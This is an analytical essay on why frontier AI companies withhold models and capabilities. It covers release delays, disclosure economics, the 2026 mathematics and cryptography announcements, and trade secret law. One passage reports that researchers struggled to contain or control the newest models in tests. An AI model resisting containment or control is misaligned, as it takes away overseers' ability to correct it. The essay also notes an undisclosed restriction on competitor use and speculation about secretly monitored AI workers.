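OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, is a possible example. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months before releasing it in September 2024. By January 2025, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was within about three points of the American frontier on SCSP's chart. DeepSeek may have learned from o1 that the approach worked, but the security agencies say it also trained R1 on data distilled from American models. DeepSeek's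 own engineering must have contributed too, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

### Mythos Preview and partial release

Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, 2026. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, staff had access for at least six weeks before the company announced the model, and internal use usually lasts weeks or months at frontier companies.

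Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it generally. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, so Anthropic gave access to a consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members were to strengthen existing code against such attacks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, its description of a model's abilities and risks, without selling the model commercially.

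By June, Anthropic had released a successor to Mythos Preview in two forms. Fable 5, the version on general sale, has safeguards that Anthropic says block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic kept this division for later versions, including those in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public waited about three and a half months from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to get a restricted version of its successor.

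Anthropic adopted the two versions to prevent misuse, but a company that cared only about profit might do something similar. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that full release would earn 10 but destroy 40% of a lead worth 30. The company would lose 12 of the lead's value and end up 2 worse off than if it had kept the model in-house. If a restricted version would earn 7 and destroy only 10% of the lead, the company would lose 3 and end up 4 better off, so releasing that version would be the most profitable of the three options.

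One of Fable 5's restrictions did concern rivals directly. In a blog post of June 10, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to make the model less effective for people using it to develop competing models. He points out that users would not be able to see this restriction, unlike the ones for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. By restricting so small a share of use, a company might protect part of its lead while losing almost no revenue.

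Companies can also earn money from a model while revealing less about it by selling finished applications. Buyers of a research assistant or coding agent can see its results but may not know what the underlying model is doing. Buck and Anders expect companies to do this more because applications have higher profit margins.

### The prediction that releases will taper off

Stix and colleagues predict that companies will increasingly keep their best systems to themselves, sometimes for as long as those systems are in use. A company might release nothing until it has a "champion", and might keep quiet about its progress so that competitors feel less pressure to speed up.

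Stix and colleagues are in effect predicting that *L* will grow until *R* is negligible by comparison. If the lead in the earlier example were worth 300 instead of 30, withholding would be more profitable if release destroyed more than about 3% of that value. A lead could become that valuable if AI's contribution to research keeps compounding and rivals cannot match it, though neither condition is certain.

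They acknowledge that they had little evidence in 2025 that companies were already moving this way. Besides GPT-4 and Voice Engine, they cite TestGen-LLM, a tool for writing software tests that Meta used only on its own platforms. This is weak evidence about general models, since a company may keep such a tool internal simply because few outsiders would buy it. Their other example is Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build safe superintelligence as its only product. It presumably plans to keep every earlier system internal, but it has no existing sales to give up.

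Participants in online debates about AI have asked whether a company could keep an entire intelligence explosion secret, meaning a period of extremely fast progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Those who think it could argue that the company could fund its research by selling weaker models, or by giving a few firms in a lucrative field such as quantitative finance limited access to stronger ones. They also argue that it could use AI systems in place of many employees who might leak the secret, because it can monitor the systems constantly and erase their memories.

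Sceptics reply that companies have so far had good reasons to release their models. Investors want to see revenue and user growth, and a successful product helps attract talented people. A small lead is also worth less when slightly worse models are cheap. Hiring would matter less once AI did most of the research, but a secret intelligence explosion could still cost tens of billions of dollars, and investors would have to provide much of that without seeing the best models sell.

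The record up to late 2026 supports the sceptics. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year when, by METR's estimate, its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Large gains from internal use did not lead it to stop selling models. Such gains might still lead a company to stop selling if they became much larger or if one company pulled well ahead of the others.

### How far ahead internal models are

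The delay between building a model and releasing it has not grown steadily. Buck and Anders count about seven months from the end of GPT-4's initial training to its release in March 2023, and ten months for o1. When they wrote their post, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview but before it released Fable 5, they thought competition was making companies release models fairly soon after finishing training and testing.

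Buck and Anders also doubt that AI companies have many important technical secrets. Models whose weights anyone can download are not far behind the leading private ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. This suggests that rivals would soon catch up whether or not a company released its model, so secrecy would protect little. But they acknowledge that distillation weakens this inference. If the developers of open models copied much of their models' ability from private ones, the performance gap understates how far behind their own methods are.

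AI companies' past secrets have differed in how much of a lead they gave. Anthropic and OpenAI both knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them, so the secret gave none of the three much of a lead over the others. OpenAI had more of an advantage with the training method behind o1. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method, in which case it did not realise how much of a lead it had.

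Buck, who already hears a good deal from people in the industry, guesses that overall, joining a frontier company would be about as informative for making AI safe as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is not an estimate of how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Buck and Anders expect the information gap to widen if a company's own AI speeds up its research enough to put it solidly ahead, because the company would then feel less pressure to release its models.

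By November 2026, the gap in capability between public and unreleased models seemed large. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that people familiar with Anthropic and OpenAI described both companies' unreleased models as far more powerful than their public ones. There was also some public evidence, since an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

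Even a short delay can create a large gap in capability. If AI doubles the speed of progress, as METR estimates happened at Anthropic, a model kept internal for three months is ahead of the public model by what used to be six months of progress. Customers could therefore fall further behind a company's own researchers even if the company released every model on the same schedule as before.

### Safety and government orders

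More than two dozen sources described to Mills a debate about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. The reasons they gave for withholding the models were mostly about safety. Researchers had struggled to contain or control the newest models in tests, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Others thought the companies could keep the models in-house and sell products for particular fields, such as mathematics and science.

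The employees feared that executives would release unsafe models to make money, whereas the concealment argument holds that profit can lead companies to keep models internal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

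Governments can also keep a model off the market when its developer wants to sell it. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, a US government directive in 2026 forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House also asked OpenAI, which agreed to a staged release, to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the intervention "hugely bearish" for investors. Because the government sought these delays, they provide little evidence of whether the companies would have profited from secrecy.

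A company may also withhold a model because it fears lawsuits over what customers do with it. Expected legal costs reduce what the company can earn from release, so they belong in *R*. If an order forbids release, the company has no decision to make.

When a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it internally, it is hard to tell whether the motive is safety or profit. Withholding the model may prevent misuse, but it also lets the company keep its private return and denies the model to rivals. Delaying training or internal use is stronger evidence of a safety motive, because it slows the company's own progress.

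On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced delays to both the release and the training of new models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, began moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work. The training delay and staff moves are hard to explain as an attempt to get further ahead, although the release pause alone would be consistent with protecting a lead.

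In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Amodei has an obvious interest in that account, but the training delay is consistent with it. The delay may have hurt Anthropic's standing with investors less than Kedrosky's comment suggests, since Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly because rumours were also circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

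## When a company gains by announcing a capability and when by hiding it

A company that keeps a model in-house can still publicise the model's capabilities, which may attract investors, staff and customers while giving away much less than release would. Economists have studied when firms volunteer this kind of information, starting from the result that, under simple conditions, almost every firm does better by disclosing than by staying silent.

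### Why silence can look like bad news

Suppose investors know only that a company's technology is worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, while the company knows the exact value and can prove it for free. If investors infer nothing from silence, they value a silent company's technology at 50, the average. Companies with technology worth more than 50 then gain by proving its value. Once they do, investors can infer that the remaining companies' technology is worth between 0 and 50, so they value it at 25. Companies with technology worth between 25 and 50 now have a reason to disclose too, which lowers investors' valuation of the rest to 12.5. This continues until every company whose technology is worth more than 0 has a reason to disclose.

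In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument economists call unravelling. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable.

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the theory that full unravelling requires that disclosure cost nothing, that outsiders can trust it, and that they know the company has something to disclose. AI companies often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. For example, a chief executive's praise for an internal model proves very little, whereas a computer-checkable mathematical proof will convince anyone who runs the check.

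### Two reasons companies stay silent

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Let it cost a company 10 to reveal its value, and let *t* be the value at which a company does equally well by speaking or staying silent. If it speaks, it ends up with *t* − 10. If every company worth less than *t* stays silent, investors value the silent ones at their average, *t*/2. The company at the threshold is therefore the one for which

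*t* − 10 = *t*/2,

which gives *t* = 20. Companies worth less than 20 stay silent, and investors value them at 10. A company worth 15 would like investors to know it, but after paying for disclosure it would have only 5.

If disclosure cost 30, the threshold would be 60 and most companies would stay silent. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes a later result of Verrecchia's in which more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it does the firm more harm. A company with a conclusive test result therefore has more reason to publish than one whose engineers only have a favorable impression of a model.

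The main cost to an AI company of announcing a capability is the proprietary cost, the loss it suffers when rivals or others act on what they learn. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), firms may disclose even when this cost is large. If firms can back up an unproven claim by visibly spending money, there is an equilibrium in which they all reveal their value. Firms worth more than the cost of proof provide the proof, and the rest spend an amount equal to their own value. But the paper's estimates also indicate that disclosure costs are high on average and vary widely between firms. Outsiders who cannot see a firm's costs will struggle to tell whether it is silent because it has little to show or because disclosure would be too costly.

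In 1985, Ronald Dye identified a different obstacle, which is that outsiders may doubt that the firm has any information to disclose. Suppose again that disclosure is free, but that 25 of every 100 companies do not know their own value, perhaps because they have not finished testing their latest model. These companies have to stay silent, and they are worth 50 on average. A third of the other 75 know they are worth less than about 33, and they can now hide among the companies that have nothing to disclose. These 25 are worth about 17 on average. Investors cannot tell the two groups apart, so they value any silent company at about 33, midway between 50 and 17, and no company worth less than that gains by disclosing its value.

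This kind of doubt is common with AI. A developer often does not know what a new model can do until someone tries the right task, and people outside the company may not know that the model exists.

### When the strongest companies hide

In both examples, the companies with weak capabilities stay silent. The argument that private gain leads to concealment holds only if companies with strong capabilities hide them, which happens only if the loss from disclosure rises with capability, and faster than the benefit.

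To see what this would take, suppose that disclosure in the earlier example still costs 10 for most companies but costs 70 for any company worth more than 90, because rivals would rush to copy it or the government would step in. A company worth 95 would end up with 25 if it disclosed, which is less than the roughly 36 at which investors value silent companies. It therefore stays silent, as does every other company worth more than 90. Because a silent company might now be one of these, investors value silent companies more highly than before, and the value below which weaker companies stay silent rises from 20 to about 46. Only companies worth between 46 and 90 disclose.

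In this example, investors value a strong company at 36 if it hides its capability, though it is worth 95. This undervaluation would immediately hurt a company that is about to sell shares. It would matter much less to one that can pay for its research from sales, or whose existing investors already know what it is hiding.

Strong companies also need weak ones to stay silent. If every company worth less than 46 started disclosing, only those worth more than 90 would still be silent, and outsiders could infer their strength. This could happen if lawsuits forced companies to reveal bad news promptly, because outsiders would then take silence as a good sign. A single company could also reveal that it was hiding something if it regularly published results on a topic and then stopped. A company with an important secret might therefore have to keep quiet about unimportant things too, or keep publishing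 lesser results so that nobody notices a gap.

### Motives to announce and to hide

Whether a company gains by announcing a capability depends on who hears about it. Investors are the most obvious audience for good news. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), and investors who pay that much are largely paying for what they expect future models to do. Announcing an impressive unreleased model can also persuade customers to wait for it instead of signing with a competitor. It can help with recruiting too, because researchers want to work where the best models are and get credit for what they do with them. And a company that can show what AI will soon be able to do has a stronger case when it asks governments for particular rules or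 funding.

Announcing a capability also informs rivals and regulators, which gives a company several reasons to hide it. Rivals may copy the capability, or at least learn that it is worth pursuing. A company that says its model can do something dangerous may cross a threshold in a law or in its own safety policy and have to take costly precautions. The government may restrict the model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

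Announcing a capability may also frighten the public. After an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the announcement to a private company saying it had produced a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reasoning that the methods should work for anything that can be tested, which unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI.

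The drawbacks of announcing a capability plausibly grow with the capability, since people have little reason to copy, restrict or fear a mediocre model. But the benefits grow too, because a feature that alarms a regulator may also excite an investor. We need evidence about companies' actual decisions to tell which effect is larger.

### A mathematics medal and a data-centre tool

OpenAI publicized the unreleased mathematics model that Acharya and Delaney use as an example of a hidden frontier, although outsiders could not use it. In July 2025, the company announced that the model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and published its solutions. Within days, Google DeepMind announced the same score for one of its own models. OpenAI's main rival evidently had the capability already, so OpenAI would have protected very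 little by staying silent and would have lost the credit for being first.

Google was much slower to announce AlphaEvolve, doing so after using its scheduling formula for more than a year. Verrecchia's model offers one explanation. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the model, Zhu points out that a proprietary cost may fall over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure and could explain why some firms report late. In the earlier example, a company worth 40 would stay silent while disclosure cost 30 but would disclose once the cost fell to 10. Google may have had less to lose from disclosure by 2025, when other companies were building their own coding agents.

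Dye's model explains why Google lost little by waiting. Nobody outside the company knew the formula existed, so nobody thought less of Google for not mentioning it. The delay may also have had more mundane causes. Google may have wanted a year of production data to confirm the saving, or its engineers may have put other work ahead of writing a paper. Google has not revealed enough about its decision to rule these explanations out, and a theory in which costs can fall at any time will fit almost any delay.

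### The race to announce mathematical results

AI companies began competing in mathematics during 2026. In August, Anthropic publicised a paper about prime numbers by an unreleased research version of Claude. Anthropic said the result was a by-product of asking the model to tackle the Riemann hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called it AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes. Competitors therefore knew, three months before the Riemann proof, that Anthropic had an unreleased model that was good at number theory and had tried it on the hypothesis.

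Secrecy was also hard to maintain. Willison recounts that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, spent almost a year on problems about the flow of fluids and had a breakthrough on August 15. They then heard that word had reached OpenAI that Anthropic had solved "a major open problem". When they got in touch, they learned that a team at OpenAI was working on a related problem with a similar approach. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster posted on social media about the pair's result on the Euler equations the night before OpenAI announced a result on the related Navier–Stokes equations in September. Willison describes the paper that followed as hastily published, and the episode became a public dispute about OpenAI's conduct.

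On October 6, OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results at once. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that an advisory group of distinguished mathematicians had recommended this. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately. The proof's file name is dated September 23, so OpenAI seems to have held it for about two weeks. Checking and packaging hundreds of papers might take about that long, and the delay is far too short to suggest that OpenAI was trying to preserve a lead.

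The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was a more important problem than any of these. Alpöge and an unreleased Claude finished their proof on the night of Sunday, November 15, and Alpöge published it that Friday, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. ABC News reports that Alpöge had messaged Dario Amodei to ask about "my ability to announce". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, adds that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which Alpöge had discussed with Anthropic's leadership.

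Anthropic would have done better to announce the proof before selling the shares if it had wanted the proof to attract capital. The rules on what companies may say around a share sale could explain why it did not, although Alpöge did not say what the constraint was. The pressure to publish seems to have come from Alpöge, who called the timing "horrible" but added, "I just could not live if I waited even longer", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). To keep such a discovery secret, a company has to restrain the person who made it, who stands to become famous and may fear that someone else will publish first.

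Investors seem to have cared less than mathematicians. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, asked why the news was not "immediately rescuing the market", and Mowshowitz titled a section of his post "The Market Does Not Care". Investors may have already priced in such progress, or they may have doubted that a proof would lead to sales. Either way, the episode is poor evidence that companies announce capabilities because doing so raises their share price.

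A week before the announcement, forecasters expected the hypothesis to be resolved around 2035, according to Yudkowsky. Within days of it, the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on prediction markets. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction. Still, the size of the change suggests that outsiders can badly underestimate an unreleased model when its developer says nothing, and that they can learn a lot from one result.

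Rivals can also learn from an announced result. Alpöge's account of the proof starts with one of the results OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the finished proof on November 16. OpenAI's publication may therefore have helped an Anthropic employee reach a more famous result six weeks later. This supports the premise that disclosure speeds up rivals, but OpenAI disclosed a mathematical idea rather than a method for building a better model.

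Secrecy would have gained Anthropic and OpenAI much less in the case of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives different bounds for the two proofs, and Anthropic's is stronger, so OpenAI had probably not just reworked Anthropic's proof in an afternoon. More likely, each company had been holding a proof, or most of one, without knowing about the other's. Neither had any exclusivity to protect, though each may have believed that it did.

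### What a proof lets outsiders check

Mathematics comes unusually close to meeting the conditions for unravelling. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Torres reports that the day after Alpöge posted it, the volunteer communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the hypothesis. They used two independent tools to confirm that it proves the right statement and several separately written checkers to confirm that the steps are valid. Up to then, no result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, although several without one had, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

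Anthropic could therefore establish the result beyond reasonable doubt without letting anyone use the model. In Verrecchia's terms, the information was as precise as possible, which favours disclosure. Very few other capabilities can be proved this way. For example, a company that believed its model had doubled the pace of its research could not prove it by publishing a file.

Even a perfect proof leaves much of a model's capability uncertain, because someone who sees only the proof cannot tell how much a person contributed, how many attempts failed or what the computing cost. Marcus stresses that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided Claude for months. Torres summarises reporting that OpenAI obtained most of its October results from a single prompt each. A developer could make its model look better or worse than it is by choosing which of these details to mention.

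### The cryptography findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about a capability with obvious potential for harm. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

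The announcement was not entirely voluntary. The companies had first told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2, three federal bodies then revealed that American companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency, in a separate notice the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

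Both standard models help explain this sequence. Before December 2, the public had no reason to think the companies knew anything about broken encryption, so their silence attracted no suspicion. After the government's notices, people knew that there was a discovery but not what it was, so they could imagine the worst, and the companies responded by releasing the reassuring facts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as strongly suggesting that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent.

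Unravelling then stopped before the companies named the vulnerable algorithms, even though naming them would have reassured everyone who relies on the others. The companies did not say, for instance, whether the elliptic-curve cryptography that Bitcoin uses to prove that the owner of some coins authorised a payment is affected. They also could not easily have declared algorithms safe one at a time, because each declaration would have narrowed the possibilities until an attacker could identify the vulnerable ones by elimination. Further disclosure would have done a lot of harm, but mostly to the public and not to the companies' profits.

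The companies had legitimate reasons both to announce the discovery and to withhold the methods. They argued that early warning gives defenders time to act, and they brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Keeping the methods secret makes it harder for attackers to repeat the discovery. Exact discovery dates would less obviously help an attacker, but they would show how long the companies had known and how early their unreleased models had reached this level, which rivals and regulators would both like to know. The companies may have left the dates out purely as a precaution, but the omission also suits their commercial interests.

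### Publishing results and hiding methods

The four cases differ in what the companies gave away and how long they waited.

| Case | Revealed | Withheld | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model (2025) | The model's existence, score and solutions | How OpenAI trained it, and access to it | Not public |
| Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) | How the system works, the scheduling formula and several savings | How Google trained the Gemini models it relies on | More than a year for the formula |
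| The Riemann proof (2026) | A complete proof that anyone can check | How Anthropic trained the model, and access to it | Four days |
| The cryptography findings (2026) | That weaknesses exist, and which newer standards are safe | The algorithms, methods and dates | "Recent months" |

In each case, outsiders learned that a company's AI could do something remarkable but not how to build one that could do the same. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) distinguishes information that costs a firm money when others learn it from information that does not. An AI company's training methods are mostly the first kind. Competitors would gain most from learning the methods, while investors, customers and job applicants care mainly about what a model can do and could seldom judge how it was trained.

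The earlier rule for disclosure, in which secrecy preserves *e* × (*T* − *T′*), shows why a company would announce a result but keep the method secret. Suppose exclusivity is worth $100 million a month and would last eight months under complete secrecy. Announcing the result might cut that to seven months, and publishing the method as well might cut it to three. If the announcement brings in $200 million, the company comes out $100 million ahead after losing one month of exclusivity. Publishing the method too would cost it another $400 million and bring in hardly anything more.

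AlphaEvolve fits this pattern less well, because Google published an account of its method. But Google kept the language models, which were the hardest part to reproduce, so a competitor with weaker models could follow the published account closely and still get less out of it.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was divided the same way. The headline estimate was published, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it. This is the clearest documented case of a company withholding information about internal use to keep it from rivals.

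A company cannot always announce a result without revealing something about its method. Some results show competitors which approach works, as OpenAI's o1 may have done for DeepSeek. If a company found that a cheap and simple technique made its models far better at research, announcing the improvement could be enough to send every competitor looking for the technique, so the company might keep the result secret too.

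### Why hidden cases are missing

All of this evidence comes from capabilities that the public eventually heard about. If one company develops 12 important capabilities in a year and announces them all, and another develops 20 but hides eight, outsiders see 12 announcements from each. They cannot use announcements, however many they collect, to work out how often companies hide capabilities.

Outsiders can learn a little more from delayed announcements, since each one shows how long a company kept a capability secret. But a list of past delays leaves out the secrets that companies are still keeping, which may be the ones they intend to keep longest. If a company makes one discovery a month and alternates between waiting one month and three years to announce it, outsiders will see only one-month delays during the first year, even though the true average is about a year and a half.

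Leaks reveal some of what companies don't announce. Mills learned from people familiar with Anthropic and OpenAI that recent internal breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. But leaks are not a random sample either, because employees are more likely to talk about something that frightens them than about a scheduling formula or a better way to filter training data.

Mathematics is also overrepresented. A famous theorem brings prestige, anyone can verify it, and it earns its discoverer almost nothing if kept secret. A technique that makes research cheaper is hard to verify from outside and most valuable while rivals lack it, so how quickly companies publish proofs is a poor guide to what they would do with such a technique. Among the cases with known delays, Google's scheduling formula had the clearest private return and stayed unannounced the longest.

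## What trade secret and securities law let a company withhold

A company that builds AI in the United States may withhold anything that no law requires it to disclose, so most of the secrecy described above is legal by default. Trade secret law also lets the company sue people who take its information and gives it grounds to resist government demands for that information. But securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to tell investors certain things and forbids it from misleading them about the rest.

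### What counts as a trade secret

The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, covers almost any business or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. An EU directive of the same year sets much the same test, requiring that the information be secret, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

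A method for training models will usually pass both tests for a trade secret, because AI companies restrict access to their code and have staff sign confidentiality agreements, and rivals would pay a great deal for a better method. A method that only combines well-known techniques can still qualify if the combination itself is not generally known.

Trade secret law is less certain to protect a method that rivals have found for themselves. Congress took much of its definition of a trade secret from a model law for the states. Under the official commentary on that law, information is no longer a trade secret once the principal people who could profit from it know it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so two or three independent discoveries might be enough to end protection. Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, so a court might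 have decided that the laws were no longer a trade secret.

Google's formula for assigning jobs to machines may not have qualified as a trade secret. Google kept it private for more than a year, but a trade secret must also be valuable because others don't know it, and the formula saves Google money whether or not others know it. Google could have argued that a competitor would need months to find its own formula, which is the kind of evidence courts often accept. But a formula tailored to Google's machines might not have been worth much to anyone else. Google published the formula in May 2025, which permanently ended any trade secret protection it had.

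Whether a benchmark score can be a trade secret depends largely on whether the model is public. Anyone with an account can test a released model, so its score is easy to find out. An unreleased model's score could qualify, because outsiders cannot test the model and a rival would like to know, for example, whether a new approach is working. The score would lose most of its value within months, however, as other models caught up.

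The claim that a model's existence is a trade secret is the weakest of these, but it could succeed. In 2004 Apple sued over leaked details of an unreleased audio device, claiming they were trade secrets. A California appeals court refused in 2006 to let Apple force the disclosure of information identifying the journalists' sources, and it did not need to decide whether the details qualified. Knowing that a rival has finished a large model could help a developer time its own release, so the fact has some value until the rival announces the model. Anthropic gave up any trade secret in the existence of Claude Mythos when it announced the model in the spring of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. The announcement did not affect its rights in how it had trained the model.

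No office registers trade secrets or checks whether they qualify. A company decides what to label confidential, and usually no one reviews that decision unless there is a lawsuit. When a company redacts a report to protect what it says are trade secrets, readers have to rely on the company's claim that the material qualifies.

### Why secrecy suits a data centre better than a patent

A company could instead patent a better way of training models or running its machines. A patent generally lasts 20 years from the filing date, and the company can enforce it even against people who later invent the same thing independently. In return, the inventor has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months.

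Publishing an invention in a patent reveals little if buyers can take the product apart anyway, but if the invention is a process that runs only inside the company's own buildings, the patent may give rivals the explanation they were missing. A patent on such a process is also hard to enforce. Suppose Google had patented AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tile sizes and another developer copied it. The copied rule would run on that developer's own chips and leave no trace in anything Google could buy or inspect, so Google would struggle to find enough evidence even to start a lawsuit. Google also might not get the patent, because the US Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable.

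Surveys of manufacturers show the same preference for secrecy over patents in protecting processes. In 1987 Richard Levin and three colleagues published the answers of 650 research executives, who rated ways of protecting innovations on a scale from 1 to 7. The executives rated secrecy above patents for preventing the copying of processes, by 4.3 to 3.5, though they rated patents above secrecy for products, by 4.3 to 3.6. They rated being ahead of competitors higher than either.

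In 1994, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 industrial laboratories, asking what share of their innovations each form of protection had effectively protected. For process innovations, the average answers were 51% for secrecy, 38% for lead time and 23% for patents. Neither survey covered anything like an AI company, and both are decades old. But the reasons for keeping processes secret apply at least as strongly to software in a private data centre as to a chemical plant, where a visitor might see the equipment.

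A company that keeps a process secret risks a competitor inventing the same process and patenting it. Since 2011, US law has given the company a defence if it was using the process commercially in the country at least a year before the competitor applied for the patent. Courts have also long held that an inventor who profits from a secret process for more than a year can lose the right to patent it, which gives a company that starts with secrecy a further reason to continue.

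### How rivals can lawfully learn a secret

Trade secret law prohibits theft, bribery and breach of confidence, but a rival that independently discovers a company's secret method can use it, sell it or publish it. Neither of the two companies that released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day could have used trade secret law to stop the other from publishing, however carefully it had guarded its own proof.

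Rivals may also reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully. The law is unsettled on whether this covers distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. The company is studying a product on public sale, but it may be breaking the terms of service or using fake accounts to do so. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. AI developers could use that reasoning against large-scale distillation.

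A method is most likely to reach a competitor through employees. They cannot legally take documents or pass on secrets, but they can take their general skill and experience to a new job. California, home to most frontier developers, enforces almost no agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Under the federal statute, a court cannot stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

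Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets after OpenAI hired several xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case, without permission to amend it again, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. A company must show more than that its employees left with valuable knowledge and joined a rival.

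Trade secret law can lengthen a company's exclusivity under secrecy (*T* in the earlier inequality, measured in months) by deterring theft, but it does nothing about independent discovery and little about people changing jobs. How long a lead in AI lasts probably depends much more on how good rivals' researchers are than on the courts.

### When a government demands a secret

A regulator that asks about internal models will often be asking for trade secrets, and neither the American nor the European trade secret statute prevents this. The American statute does not restrict lawful government activity, and the European one leaves in force any law that requires companies to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property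 for public use.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that a trade secret can count as property under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data that had cost it more than $20 million to develop. It objected when the agency planned to disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court's ruling depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. From 1978, the statute specified how the agency would use and disclose companies' data. The Court found no taking of data submitted under those terms, because Monsanto had submitted it knowing the terms, in return for permission to sell its products.

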